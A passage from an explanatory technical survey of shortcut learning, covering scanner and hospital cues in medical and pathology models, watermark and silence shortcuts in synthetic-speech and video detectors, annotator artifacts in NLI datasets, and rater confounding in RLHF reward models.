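Heatmaps also have trouble with cues that are not in any one place. Contrast and sharpness differ between scanners, but they affect the whole image, including the lungs. Zhang and colleagues look for these cues with what they call shortcut detectives:

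1. Take 46,894 normal chest X-rays, split them at random into two halves, and change the contrast of one half.
2. Train a network to tell the halves apart. Contrast is the only systematic difference, so the network has to learn it.
3. Check that the network can't separate COVID-19 positives from negatives in a dataset without a contrast difference, and that it can when the researchers add one.
4. Apply it to the dataset in question. An AUC far from 0.5 in either direction means that contrast differs between the labels.

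On COVIDx, the detectives separated positives from negatives with an AUC of 0.81 using contrast and 0.84 using sharpness, though they had learned nothing about COVID-19. On the Wisconsin, Spanish and MIDRC datasets, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. These results are about the datasets, so they don't prove that the COVIDx network used contrast or sharpness, but they make both good candidate explanations for its failure elsewhere.

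### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

A foundation model turns an image into a numerical description called an embedding. If the embeddings emphasise marks of the images' origin, every classifier built on them may rely on those marks.

Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images. They used 2,597 negative X-rays from the NIH and 535 X-rays from GitHub-COVID, both positive and negative. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two labels, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative GitHub images as positive.

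To see why, they used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that divides the similarity between two image embeddings among pairs of regions, one from each image. PubMedCLIP gave two positive X-rays similar embeddings largely because both had text on them. If negative GitHub images also carried such text, this could explain the false alarms. The evidence is only suggestive, because the explanation is itself a kind of heatmap.

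According to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, PubMedCLIP inherited its attention to text from CLIP, the general model it is based on. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and words in a picture often help with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models trained to match different crops of the same picture, relied on the truck itself where CLIP relied on a logo. But on pictures of fish, they responded to the people holding the fish, who were often in the centre of the picture and so survived the cropping. The training method therefore affects which shortcuts a model learns, even without labels.

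Image processing can become a cue in the same way. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which flags a product when its picture differs too much from pictures of sound ones. Part of its score came from fine detail in the background. When they switched to a better resizing method, which smooths out such detail, the detector missed 26% of defects instead of 4%, because it had come to depend on a trace of the old processing.

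### Pathology foundation models

Tissue images are hard for foundation models because laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which affects the whole image. A classifier can usually identify an image's hospital from its embedding. A more informative measure is whether the hospital or the biology has more influence on which embeddings are close together.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten models on 2,000 small patches of tissue from five cancer types and five medical centers. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the closest embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

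$$R=\frac{B}{C}$$

*B* is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type, added up over all patches, and *C* is the number from the same center. A value below 1 means that center matches are more common. In this dataset, two patches drawn at random have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a center, so embeddings with no information about either would score about 1.

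Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Classifiers built on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the center with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

de Jong and colleagues also showed how this leads to wrong diagnoses. They classified each patch by a vote of its nearest neighbours and looked at patches where breast and colon cancer were confused. Each of these cancers had patches from all five centers, so if the center had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours that voted for the wrong cancer would come from the same center as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

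The ratio has a drawback, in that a neighbour with the same cancer type and the same center adds one to both counts and pulls the index towards 1. Kömen and colleagues use a different version in their benchmark, PathoROB, which ignores such neighbours:

$$\text{RI}=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

*SO* is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another center, and *OS* is the number with other biology from the same center. This index runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means that biology has more influence than the center. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models in Kömen and colleagues' study scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). Reliance on the center can cause serious errors. BIFOLD describes a classifier that classified a clearly malignant patch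 as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) found that the newer index can depend on a small part of the data. On Camelyon, a set of lymph node images, the index uses each patch's 11 nearest neighbours, most of which share the patch's biology and medical center. The first neighbour that differs in only one of these typically ranks about 149th. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the score, and different models were scored on different patches.

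Their alternative gives every patch a score. It finds the five nearest patches of each informative kind, however far away they are, and compares the average distances:

$$m_i=\frac{d_i^{OS}-d_i^{SO}}{d_i^{OS}+d_i^{SO}}$$

The margin *m_i* is positive when a patch is closer to patches with the same biology from other centers than to patches with different biology from its own center, and negative when the reverse is true. Virchow2's median margin on Camelyon was 0.20, which means the patches with different biology were about 1.5 times as far away as those with the same biology. Hibou-L's median was −0.44.

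All 20 models had some patches with negative margins. The share of patches with margins at or below zero was 12.9% for Virchow2 and 99.3% for Hibou-L. CONCH had the same median margin as Virchow2, but its share was 22.5%. Specialised pathology training did not guarantee robustness. DINOv2, trained on ordinary photographs, had a higher median margin than 11 of the pathology models, though it was worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

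A margin describes the embeddings, but a classifier trained on them might not use the information about the center. Grisi and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between center and diagnosis. Models with higher median margins lost less performance, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three benchmarks. The correlations were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, on centers absent from the training data. The older index predicted the losses about as well, so the margin's main advantage is that it shows which patches are vulnerable. Both measures require records of where each image came from and can't detect a cue that wasn't recorded.

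Fine-tuning a trained model can improve these scores. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes training seven models to match images of the same tissue made with different stains and scanners. The PathoROB index rose for all seven, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The researchers used that index to choose which version of each model to keep, so the gains may be slightly overstated. But the models also got better at matching tissue across stains and scanners left out of the training, which suggests the improvement is real.

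### What each test can miss

| Test | Example finding | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out sources | DeGrave and colleagues' networks lost about half of their performance | Some shortcuts also work elsewhere, and a drop can come from different patients or labels |
| Editing one mark | Swapping a marker changed the log odds far more than almost any random patch | Covers only suspected marks, and other marks may carry the same information |
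| Image translation | Markers, borders and lung opacity differed between positives and negatives | Changes real signs and marks together |
| Adding a disease with a generator | Cooke and colleagues saw predictions for other diseases change | The edit may add other conditions or leave its own trace |
| Heatmaps, single or grouped | Pointed to markers, shoulders and the horse tag | Highlight conspicuous marks that the model doesn't use, and can't isolate contrast or sharpness |
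| Shortcut detectives | Zhang and colleagues found contrast and sharpness cues in COVIDx | Test the dataset, not the model, and only for the chosen cue |
| Distances between embeddings | Grisi and colleagues found vulnerable patches in all 20 models | Need source records, and measure the risk before a classifier is trained |

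## Watermarks carried by only one class

Many generators of speech, images and video now watermark everything they produce so that people can later check where a file came from. Real recordings usually have no watermark. When a detector is trained on both, its training data therefore contains a feature that occurs only in the fakes. DeGrave and colleagues' first COVID-19 dataset had a similar flaw, because the examples for each label came from a different source.

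*The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) examines the problem in speech. Chatterbox, an open-source speech generator, adds an inaudible watermark called PerTh to every clip, which a matching decoder can recover. Müller and Debus released *WASP*, a collection of clips that includes output from six speech generators. Four of the six add a watermark by default, and three of those four use PerTh.

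### Two detectors that differ in one respect

Müller and Debus trained two copies of AASIST, a neural network that detects synthetic speech, on the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark. They trained one with the PerTh watermark on every fake clip but none of the real ones, and the other with no watermarks. All other settings were the same. They then tested both copies on the benchmark's 71,237 evaluation clips, adding the watermark to the fakes, the real speech, both or neither.

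They measured performance by equal error rate (EER). A detector gives each clip a score and labels it fake if the score is above some threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer real clips but misses more fakes. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real clips flagged equals the share of fakes missed. Guessing gives an EER of 50%, and an EER above 50% means real clips tend to score higher than fakes.

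| Test clips | Clips with the mark | EER, clean-trained | EER, watermark-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Real speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Both | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | None | 14.3% | 23.0% |
| In-the-Wild | None | 18.7% | 27.4% |

The figures are averages over three training runs. The watermark-trained detector looks almost perfect on test data like its training data. But in training, the mark alone separated fakes from real speech, so the detector could classify them without learning what synthetic speech sounds like. Without the mark, its EER is more than twice the clean-trained detector's. The last two rows show that this shortcut does harm even when nobody is trying to fool the detector. In-the-Wild, for instance, consists of real and fake recordings of public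 figures, with no watermark added to either.

Detectors in use have a fixed threshold, so Müller and Debus also counted errors at a score of 0.5. The watermark-trained detector missed 80% of fakes without a watermark, compared with 37% for the clean-trained detector. It also flagged 58% of watermarked real clips as fake, compared with 0.3% for the clean-trained detector. An attacker could therefore hide a fake by removing its watermark, or discredit a real recording by adding one.

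The EER can hide the second problem. When both classes carry the mark, the watermark-trained detector's EER is only 17.4%, yet it flags 58% of the real clips at the fixed threshold. The EER looks better because it uses a threshold chosen for each test, and a higher threshold separates marked fakes from marked real speech fairly well.

The clean-trained detector makes this a strong experiment because, if PerTh simply damaged the audio, both detectors should do badly on marked clips. The clean-trained detector's EER varied from 10.7% to 16.4%, in the direction one would expect if PerTh made it score clips as slightly more synthetic. That effect is small compared with the other detector's rise from 0.7% to 74.6%, so the training data must cause most of the difference. Two other detector designs gave similar results. Their EERs were 0.3% and 0.5% with marks only on fakes, and 80.3% and 67.0%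 with marks only on real speech, while their clean-trained versions stayed between 5.4% and 10.8% throughout.

### A commercial detector

Müller and Debus then tested a commercial detector that they could use only through its public interface. They added different watermarks to copies of 100 real English clips, so each copy differed from its original only in the watermark. The detector gives each clip a "fakeness" score from 0% to 100%.

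| Watermark added to real speech | Real clips flagged as fake | Average fakeness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 7.8% |
| WavMark | 0% | 4.3% |
| AudioSeal | 7% | 13.0% |
| SilentCipher | 10% | 13.1% |
| PerTh | 13% | 19.3% |
| All four | 8% | 15.9% |

The vendor confirmed that the detector's training data included a substantial amount of speech from Chatterbox and two other generators that add PerTh by default. Müller and Debus conclude that the detector had learned the same shortcut. They suggest that the training data also contained some speech marked with SilentCipher or AudioSeal, but they saw no sign that it contained speech marked with WavMark.

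The evidence for PerTh is fairly good, but the rest of the pattern is less certain. With 100 clips, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2% to 10% for unmarked speech and 8% to 21% for speech with PerTh. AudioSeal added only three false alarms. A simple rule that PerTh means "fake" would also predict at least 13 false alarms when all four marks are present. There were eight, though the other marks may have interfered with PerTh. There was also no clean-trained version of this detector for comparison. Müller (2026) works for Resemble AI, which makes PerTh and Chatterbox, and in his summary for the company he acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify the vendor's explanation.

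The commercial detector caught nearly all fakes with or without the watermark, with an average fakeness score near 99%. Müller and Debus attribute this to the detector's much larger training set, from which it had also learned real signs of synthesis.

A little arithmetic shows why a detector can have one weakness without the other. Suppose a share *q* of the fakes in the training data carry a mark and no real clips do. For a clip without a mark, Bayes' rule gives

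$$\frac{P(\text{fake}\mid\text{no mark})}{P(\text{real}\mid\text{no mark})}=(1-q)\,\frac{P(\text{fake})}{P(\text{real})}$$

In the controlled experiment, every fake carried a mark (*q* = 1), so every unmarked training clip was real. If only half the fakes carry a mark, its absence only halves the odds that a clip is fake, and the detector has to learn other cues to catch the rest. Every marked training clip is still fake, however small *q* is. Adding unmarked fakes to the training data should therefore make it harder to hide a fake, but it does not prevent false alarms on real speech. The vendor's value of *q* is unknown, but it was probably well below 1 because some widely used generators add no watermark.

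### Marking both classes

To remove the shortcut, Müller and Debus trained AASIST on the original data and a copy in which every clip, real or fake, carried the PerTh watermark. Half of each class then had the mark, so it no longer predicted the label.

On unmarked ASVspoof 2019 clips, the EER fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the clean-trained detector's 13.8%. It fell from 23.0% to 14.6% on ASVspoof 2021 and from 27.4% to 17.4% on In-the-Wild, both about the same as the clean-trained detector's rates. Adding PerTh to real speech now changed the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

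This remedy works only if the developer knows which watermarks the fakes carry and can add them to real recordings. Developers can add PerTh and the other three marks in the commercial test because all four can be applied to a finished recording. Adding a watermark is harder when a generator builds it in as it creates the content. The experiment also used a single watermark for both training and testing. If a new generator introduced a different mark, its fakes would cause the same problem again until the developer added that mark to real speech too.

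### Visible watermarks in video

Some video generators put a visible logo on their output. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) tested ten detectors on 700 generated videos and 600 real ones. Painting over the logos lowered the detection rate on generated videos by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Adding OpenAI's Sora 2 logo to real videos lowered accuracy on those videos by 6.4 to 9.0 points for eight detectors and made no significant difference for the other two.

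Painting over a logo may itself leave traces. To measure that effect, Wang and colleagues painted over an area of the same size elsewhere in the video and left the logo in place. For six detectors, this lowered the detection rate by at most 2 points, compared with 5.5 to 9.1 points when they removed the logo. Removing the logo with a different program gave similar results.

The experiment has no detectors trained without watermarks, so it can't fully separate a learned shortcut from a direct effect of the logo on the video. One of the ten detectors, D3, looks for unnatural motion and needs no training, yet its detection rate fell by 6.6 points without the logos. D3 can't have learned to associate logos with fakes, so a logo may affect its measurements in some other way, for instance by staying still while the rest of the picture moves.

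Retraining the two strongest detectors gave better evidence of a learned shortcut. Adding generated videos without logos and real videos with logos to their training data recovered 3.4 to 3.8 points on each test, about two fifths of the loss, and hardly changed performance on ordinary videos. The loss also depended heavily on the generator. Removing the prominent Sora 2 logo lowered four detectors' scores by 11 to 14 points, while the loss was about 3 to 6 points for Pika and Open-Sora 2, whose marks were weaker or sometimes absent.

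### Watermarks as a disturbance

Watermarks can also affect detectors that never saw them in training. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a shortcut from domain shift, a change in conditions that makes the task harder for almost any model. Background noise is one example, and an unfamiliar watermark can act in much the same way.

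Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures*, added nine kinds of watermark to real and fake speech in equal proportion, so that the watermarks gave no clue to the label. They tested detectors trained on unmarked speech. On the In-the-Wild dataset, one detector's equal error rate rose from 7.32% without watermarks to 8.46% when three quarters of the clips had them. In a separate test of single watermarks, AudioSeal raised it only to 7.46%, while WavMark raised it to 9.90%.

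A watermark can make a fake image look more real to a detector. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, tested nine existing detectors on real and fake faces. On average, the detectors caught 43.1% of fakes without a watermark, 38.0% with one common watermark and 37.5% with another. Accuracy on real faces rose slightly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the watermarks overlap with the traces of forgery that detectors look for. JPEG compression had a larger effect, reducing the share of fakes caught to 21.8%.

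The same kind of mark may therefore help fakes evade a detector trained without any examples of it, but make them easier to detect if the mark appeared only on fakes in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues also tried training on speech in which half the clips carried watermarks, regardless of label. The results were mixed. For the same detector, the EER on unmarked In-the-Wild clips rose from 7.32% to 8.21%. When three quarters of the clips carried watermarks absent from the training data, it rose from 13.41% to 15.66%. Müller and Debus had more success with marking both classes, but their detector had a watermark shortcut to remove, and Zhang and colleagues' did not. Müller and Debus's remedy also only brought performance back to roughly the clean-trained level, without clearly exceeding it. Marking both classes is therefore a sensible response to a mark that is already more common in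 one class, but not a reliable way to prepare a detector for watermarks in general.

### Silence as an unintended mark

Speech detectors learned a similar shortcut before watermarks became common. In the ASVspoof 2019 dataset, real recordings tend to begin and end with longer silences than fakes. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers usually trim silence from the recordings they use to train speech generators, so the generators produce little of it. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) reports a median of 0.77 seconds of silence at the start of real evaluation clips and 0.05 seconds at the start of fakes.

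Müller and colleagues trained a small network only on the length of the opening silence, and it reached an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1%. They also trained a more capable detector on the full recordings, and its EER rose from 7.35% on unaltered test clips to 35.3% when they trimmed the silence. Müller and Debus therefore trimmed silence before testing watermarks, because both of their detectors could otherwise have used it.

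Elabid and Arar trained small classifiers on the output of WavLM, a pretrained speech model, with and without the silence, and tested each both ways. The EERs for one of its layers were:

| Training clips | Tested with silence | Tested without silence |
|---|---|---|
| With silence | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Without silence | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Removing the silence makes the classifier trained with it do much worse but hardly affects the one trained without it. Even the classifier trained without silence has an EER of 5.99%, though, so retraining leaves most of the increase from 1.48%. The 1.48% figure made the benchmark look easier than it is. On In-the-Wild, where fakes tend to have more opening silence than real clips, a classifier that used only silence did no better than guessing.

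Adding more training data can strengthen a shortcut. The organisers of ASVspoof 5, a later benchmark, trimmed the silence from its test clips but not from its training clips. Rubio and colleagues found that adding these training clips to the ASVspoof 2019 training set made silence an even stronger clue to the label.

Silence can also contain legitimate evidence, because a generator may fail to reproduce the faint background noise of a real room. Müller and colleagues therefore object only to the difference in the length of silence between the classes, and recommend distributing it evenly. Removing silence altogether loses that evidence but can still improve detection. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports that masking silence improved a detector's performance by 26% and 18% in two rounds of a contest to detect other participants' fakes.

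### When a detector should use the watermark

Müller and Debus want detectors to ignore watermarks because an attacker can remove or forge them, though a watermark is useful evidence if nobody has tampered with it. They cite work in which converting a recording to another voice, or even to the same one, erased the watermarks of five systems, and other work in which attackers replaced a watermark with a forged one almost every time. They recommend checking for watermarks separately, with the dedicated decoder, and training the detector to judge the speech itself.

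A separate check also makes it easier to treat a missing mark differently from one that is present. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested OpenAI's check for SynthID, an invisible watermark, on images posted to social media while OpenAI was still introducing it. The check found the mark in none of the real images and in only 36 of 200 GPT-Image-2 images. Finding the mark was therefore strong evidence that an image was generated, but with *q* at 0.18, not finding it lowers the odds of a fake by only 18%.

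Some systems combine the two kinds of evidence. *Beyond Generation* (2026) found that Google's Gemini recognised all of the tested images it had generated, even after the researchers removed every watermark. SynthID raised Gemini's confidence, but like the commercial speech detector, Gemini did not need the mark to catch fakes. Those comparisons used only generated images, so they don't show whether adding SynthID to a real photograph would cause a false alarm.

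In *FakeMark*, Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2025) deliberately link each watermark to the speech generator that made the clip. Their detector uses both the watermark and the generator's own traces, and can still identify the generator if one of them is missing. This suits finding out which system produced a fake. A forged watermark can do more harm when the goal is to decide whether a recording is real, because it may discredit a genuine speaker.

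Keeping the checks separate lets an investigator notice and look into cases where the decoder finds a watermark but the detector finds no sign of synthetic speech. A single combined score would hide this conflict. Separate checks do not prevent forgery, since a decoder will also accept a well-forged mark.

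## Writers and raters as sources

Data can reveal which person it came from, much as a watermark reveals which program made a recording, but writers and raters leave different traces. A writer composes the examples, so the writer's vocabulary and favourite constructions end up in the text that the model reads. A rater judges text that someone or something else wrote, so the rater's taste affects the label but not the text. Because a reward model receives only a prompt and a response, it can learn who the rater was only if the prompt or the response identifies the rater.

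### Habits that many writers share

The best-known early evidence about writers comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build large datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of these three labels.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Even with no premise to infer from, the classifier was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more genres, it was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural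 Language Inference* (2018) tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets and found that they did significantly better than always choosing the most common label on six.

The clues came from shortcuts the workers took. To contradict a premise, they often added "nobody" or "no". To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a reason or purpose the premise didn't mention. To write an entailed one, they used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog", or deleted words. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors" and made a neutral hypothesis by adding "to catch a stick".

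Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models trained on the full task. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that the models used the same clues as the classifier, though examples with obvious wording may also be easier to reason about. Deleting the easy examples can create new clues. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a clue to those labels.

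*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI, whose hypotheses were written by crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models also reveal their labels. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share writing patterns.

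A model can use habits this widespread to predict the label, even though they don't identify the writer. Testing on new writers would therefore not expose the shortcut, because new writers following the same instructions would probably have the same habits.

### Habits of individual writers

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for individual writers' habits in three datasets that record who wrote each example: MNLI (also called MultiNLI), OpenBookQA (questions based on science facts) and CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge). A few writers produced most of the examples, especially in the two question sets. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

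They ran three tests with BERT, a widely used language model:

1. Add the writer's ID to each example, and see whether accuracy on the task improves.
2. Train the model to name the writer of an example, choosing between the five most prolific writers and "other".
3. Hold out all the examples by certain writers, and compare accuracy on them with accuracy on a random held-out set of the same size.

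They ran the third test separately on each of the five most prolific writers, and on five groups of five writers who had each contributed little.

| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without the writer's ID | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the writer's ID | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Recognising prolific writers (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.8 for the most prolific | 0.76 to 0.91 | Below 0.5 |
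| Change on held-out groups of writers, in points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |
| Change on single held-out writers, in points | −13.5 to +8.2 | −3.8 to +7.7 | −3.0 to +4.6 |

Adding the writer's ID improved accuracy on all three datasets, but the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12). The ID must have helped by showing how a particular writer's content relates to the label. For example, one writer might use "some" mainly in entailments and another mainly in neutral sentences. The ID alone doesn't predict the label, because MNLI's writers produced one hypothesis for each label, and in the question sets every answer option has the same ID. A source-only baseline would therefore do no better than guessing, so a low score on it doesn't rule out a writer shortcut.

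The clearest failure on new writers is in OpenBookQA, where accuracy fell by at least 12 points for each of the five groups. The sizes of the drops are uncertain because the smallest group supplied only about 44 questions, but the direction is consistent. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell for two groups and rose for three, with standard deviations of 7 to 11 points across repeated runs, so that test is weak evidence by itself.

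Accuracy on a held-out writer could also drop or rise because that writer's questions are harder or easier than the others. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a prolific writer's held-out examples into the training set, and removed other examples to keep its size the same. If the questions were simply hard, training on a few of them should make little difference. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for every prolific writer tested.

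Unfamiliarity with a writer therefore hurt the model's performance a lot, even for writers whose questions it had handled well from the start. The check doesn't show what the model learned from the added examples. It may have learned to recognize a habit of the writer's that gives away the right answer, or it may have become familiar with the subjects the writer tends to ask about, which is more legitimate.

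In MNLI, moving examples changed accuracy only marginally, so differences in difficulty probably explain most of the variation between its writers. Geva and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size and more even division of work made the model less sensitive to individual writers. Giving the model the writer's ID still added 1.6 points, which is highly significant for a dataset this large. But the model could seldom recognise the writer from the text, so it had little chance to use that information without the ID.

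### How a rater's identity reaches the model

For a rater, the text contains no such fingerprint. What a reward model can learn depends on which raters judged which pairs. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* and *y′* for the two responses, *r* for the rater and *L* = 1 for a preference for *y*. Then

$$P(L=1\mid x,y,y')=\sum_r P(L=1\mid x,y,y',r)\,P(r\mid x,y,y')$$

This is the mixture formula of Marty and colleagues with raters in place of environments. If raters are assigned to pairs at random, each rater's weight is the same for every input, and the model learns the group's average preference. If the prompt or the responses make some raters more likely than others to have judged the pair, the model gives those raters' preferences more weight for that input.

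A rater can become recognisable in at least three ways.

**Prompts written by raters.** Chat services often show a user two answers to their own question and ask which is better. The rater also wrote the prompt, so anything that reveals the writer can reveal the rater. Hired raters sometimes write prompts too. OpenAI asked its contractors to write prompts for the first InstructGPT models because customers were not yet sending many instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

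A company may assign medical questions to doctors, or prompts about violence to a safety team. The topic then indicates who the raters were, even though they wrote none of the text.

**Time period.** Raters and their instructions change over time. The input doesn't include the date, but a prompt about a recent event can hint at it, as can the style of the responses if the developer has changed the model that generates them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest looking for sudden changes in the labels around the time of new instructions, new model versions and changes in a vendor's policies.

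An invented example shows the effect. Suppose people rate answers to their own prompts. Experts write 90% of the technical prompts and 10% of the rest. Given a detailed answer and a brief one, 80% of experts prefer the detailed one, whatever the prompt, and so do 30% of other people. The share of raters who choose the detailed answer is then

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.3=0.75$$

for technical prompts, and

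$$0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.3=0.35$$

for the rest. If the two groups were equally large and prompts went to raters at random, the share would be 55% for both kinds.

| Prompts | Raters who prefer detail, own prompts | Score advantage of detail | Raters who prefer detail, random assignment | Score advantage of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 75% | +1.10 | 55% | +0.20 |
| Other | 35% | −0.62 | 55% | +0.20 |

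The score advantages are the log odds of the shares, which a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss would learn if it fitted the shares exactly. It would reward detail on technical prompts and penalise it elsewhere, although no one's taste in this example depends on the prompt. A beginner who asks a technical question would get the detailed answer that experts like, though only 30% of beginners want it.

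These predictions hold as long as the same people ask the same kinds of question, but they fail when beginners start asking technical ones. They can also lead a developer to conclude wrongly that technical questions call for detail. The developer can't discover this mistake from the pooled labels, because they would look the same if everyone wanted more detail on technical topics.

### A causal account

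Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this problem in terms of medical trials. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, the person who sees them is the patient, and the preference is the outcome. The notation *L*(*x*; *y*, *y′*) stands for the preference a person would express if shown prompt *x* and responses *y* and *y′*, whether or not they ever see them. A reward model is meant to predict the average of *L* for any prompt and pair of responses, but the data contain only the preferences of people who actually saw them.

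The two averages are equal,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')]=\mathbb{E}[L\mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y'],$$

under three conditions. The recorded label must be the preference that the person would express for what they were shown (consistency). Every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing (positivity). And the preferences people would express must be independent of what they happen to see (unconfoundedness).

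Prompts that raters write themselves violate the last condition. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other users do. Expertise is a confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes the confounding. Experts and beginners still disagree, but the prompt no longer indicates which of them gave the label.

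If the developer knows each rater's group, a model can learn each group's preferences separately. This works only where the groups overlap, meaning each has some chance of judging every kind of pair. If no beginner rates an answer to a technical question, the data can't show what beginners would prefer there. Exact prompts almost never recur, so the overlap has to be in broader features, such as topic, tone and level of detail.

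They tested the effect of overlap on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Raters judged one part of it by which response was more helpful and the other by which was more harmless, and the prompts in the two parts differ noticeably. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) had added synthetic labels to the dataset for *Distributional Preference Learning*, so that each pair also had a label for the other objective. That let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set how closely the prompt and the objective went together:

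$$\rho=P(\text{type}(X)=C)$$

Here type(*X*) is the part of the dataset that the prompt came from, and *C* is the objective behind the label. At ρ = 1, every pair has the label for its original objective, as in the real dataset. At ρ = 0.5, the prompt's type does not predict the objective.

They trained reward models on 30,000 pairs at each of six values of ρ and gave the models the objective behind each label. The basic model received the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model first computed a shared description of the text, then scored it with a separate component for each objective. The adversarial model added a penalty for descriptions from which another network could predict the objective. Each cell gives accuracy on test pairs whose objective matched the prompt type, then on pairs whose objective did not.

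| ρ | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9% / 60.0% | 66.0% / 62.9% | 66.3% / 63.7% |
| 0.6 | 61.3% / 59.6% | 67.0% / 62.4% | 67.3% / 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 62.5% / 58.4% | 67.2% / 60.6% | 67.6% / 62.3% |
| 0.8 | 63.7% / 56.7% | 67.6% / 58.6% | 67.9% / 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 64.2% / 55.9% | 67.9% / 56.3% | 68.4% / 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 64.1% / 54.9% | 67.9% / 53.8% | 68.4% / 53.5% |

As ρ rose, the models improved slightly on matched pairs and got much worse on mismatched ones, much like Zech and colleagues' networks when pneumonia rates at the two hospitals diverged. At ρ = 0.9, the training data still included about 3,000 mismatched pairs, but the two-headed model had already lost 6.6 of the 9.1 points it would lose by ρ = 1. The adversarial penalty helped only while some overlap remained.

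Even at ρ = 0.5, the two-headed model was 3.1 points worse on mismatched pairs. Prompt type can't explain that gap, but the synthetic labels may be harder to predict. At ρ = 1 the gap was 14 points, and confounding accounts for roughly the additional 11.

The experiment is good evidence that tying prompts to objectives stops a model from applying an objective to unfamiliar prompts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary preference data, where nobody tells the model the objective. The experiment's two objectives also often conflict, while most raters working from the same instructions probably differ less. The researchers did not measure ρ for any group of real users, so the size of the effect in a deployed system is unknown.

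### Tests on unseen raters

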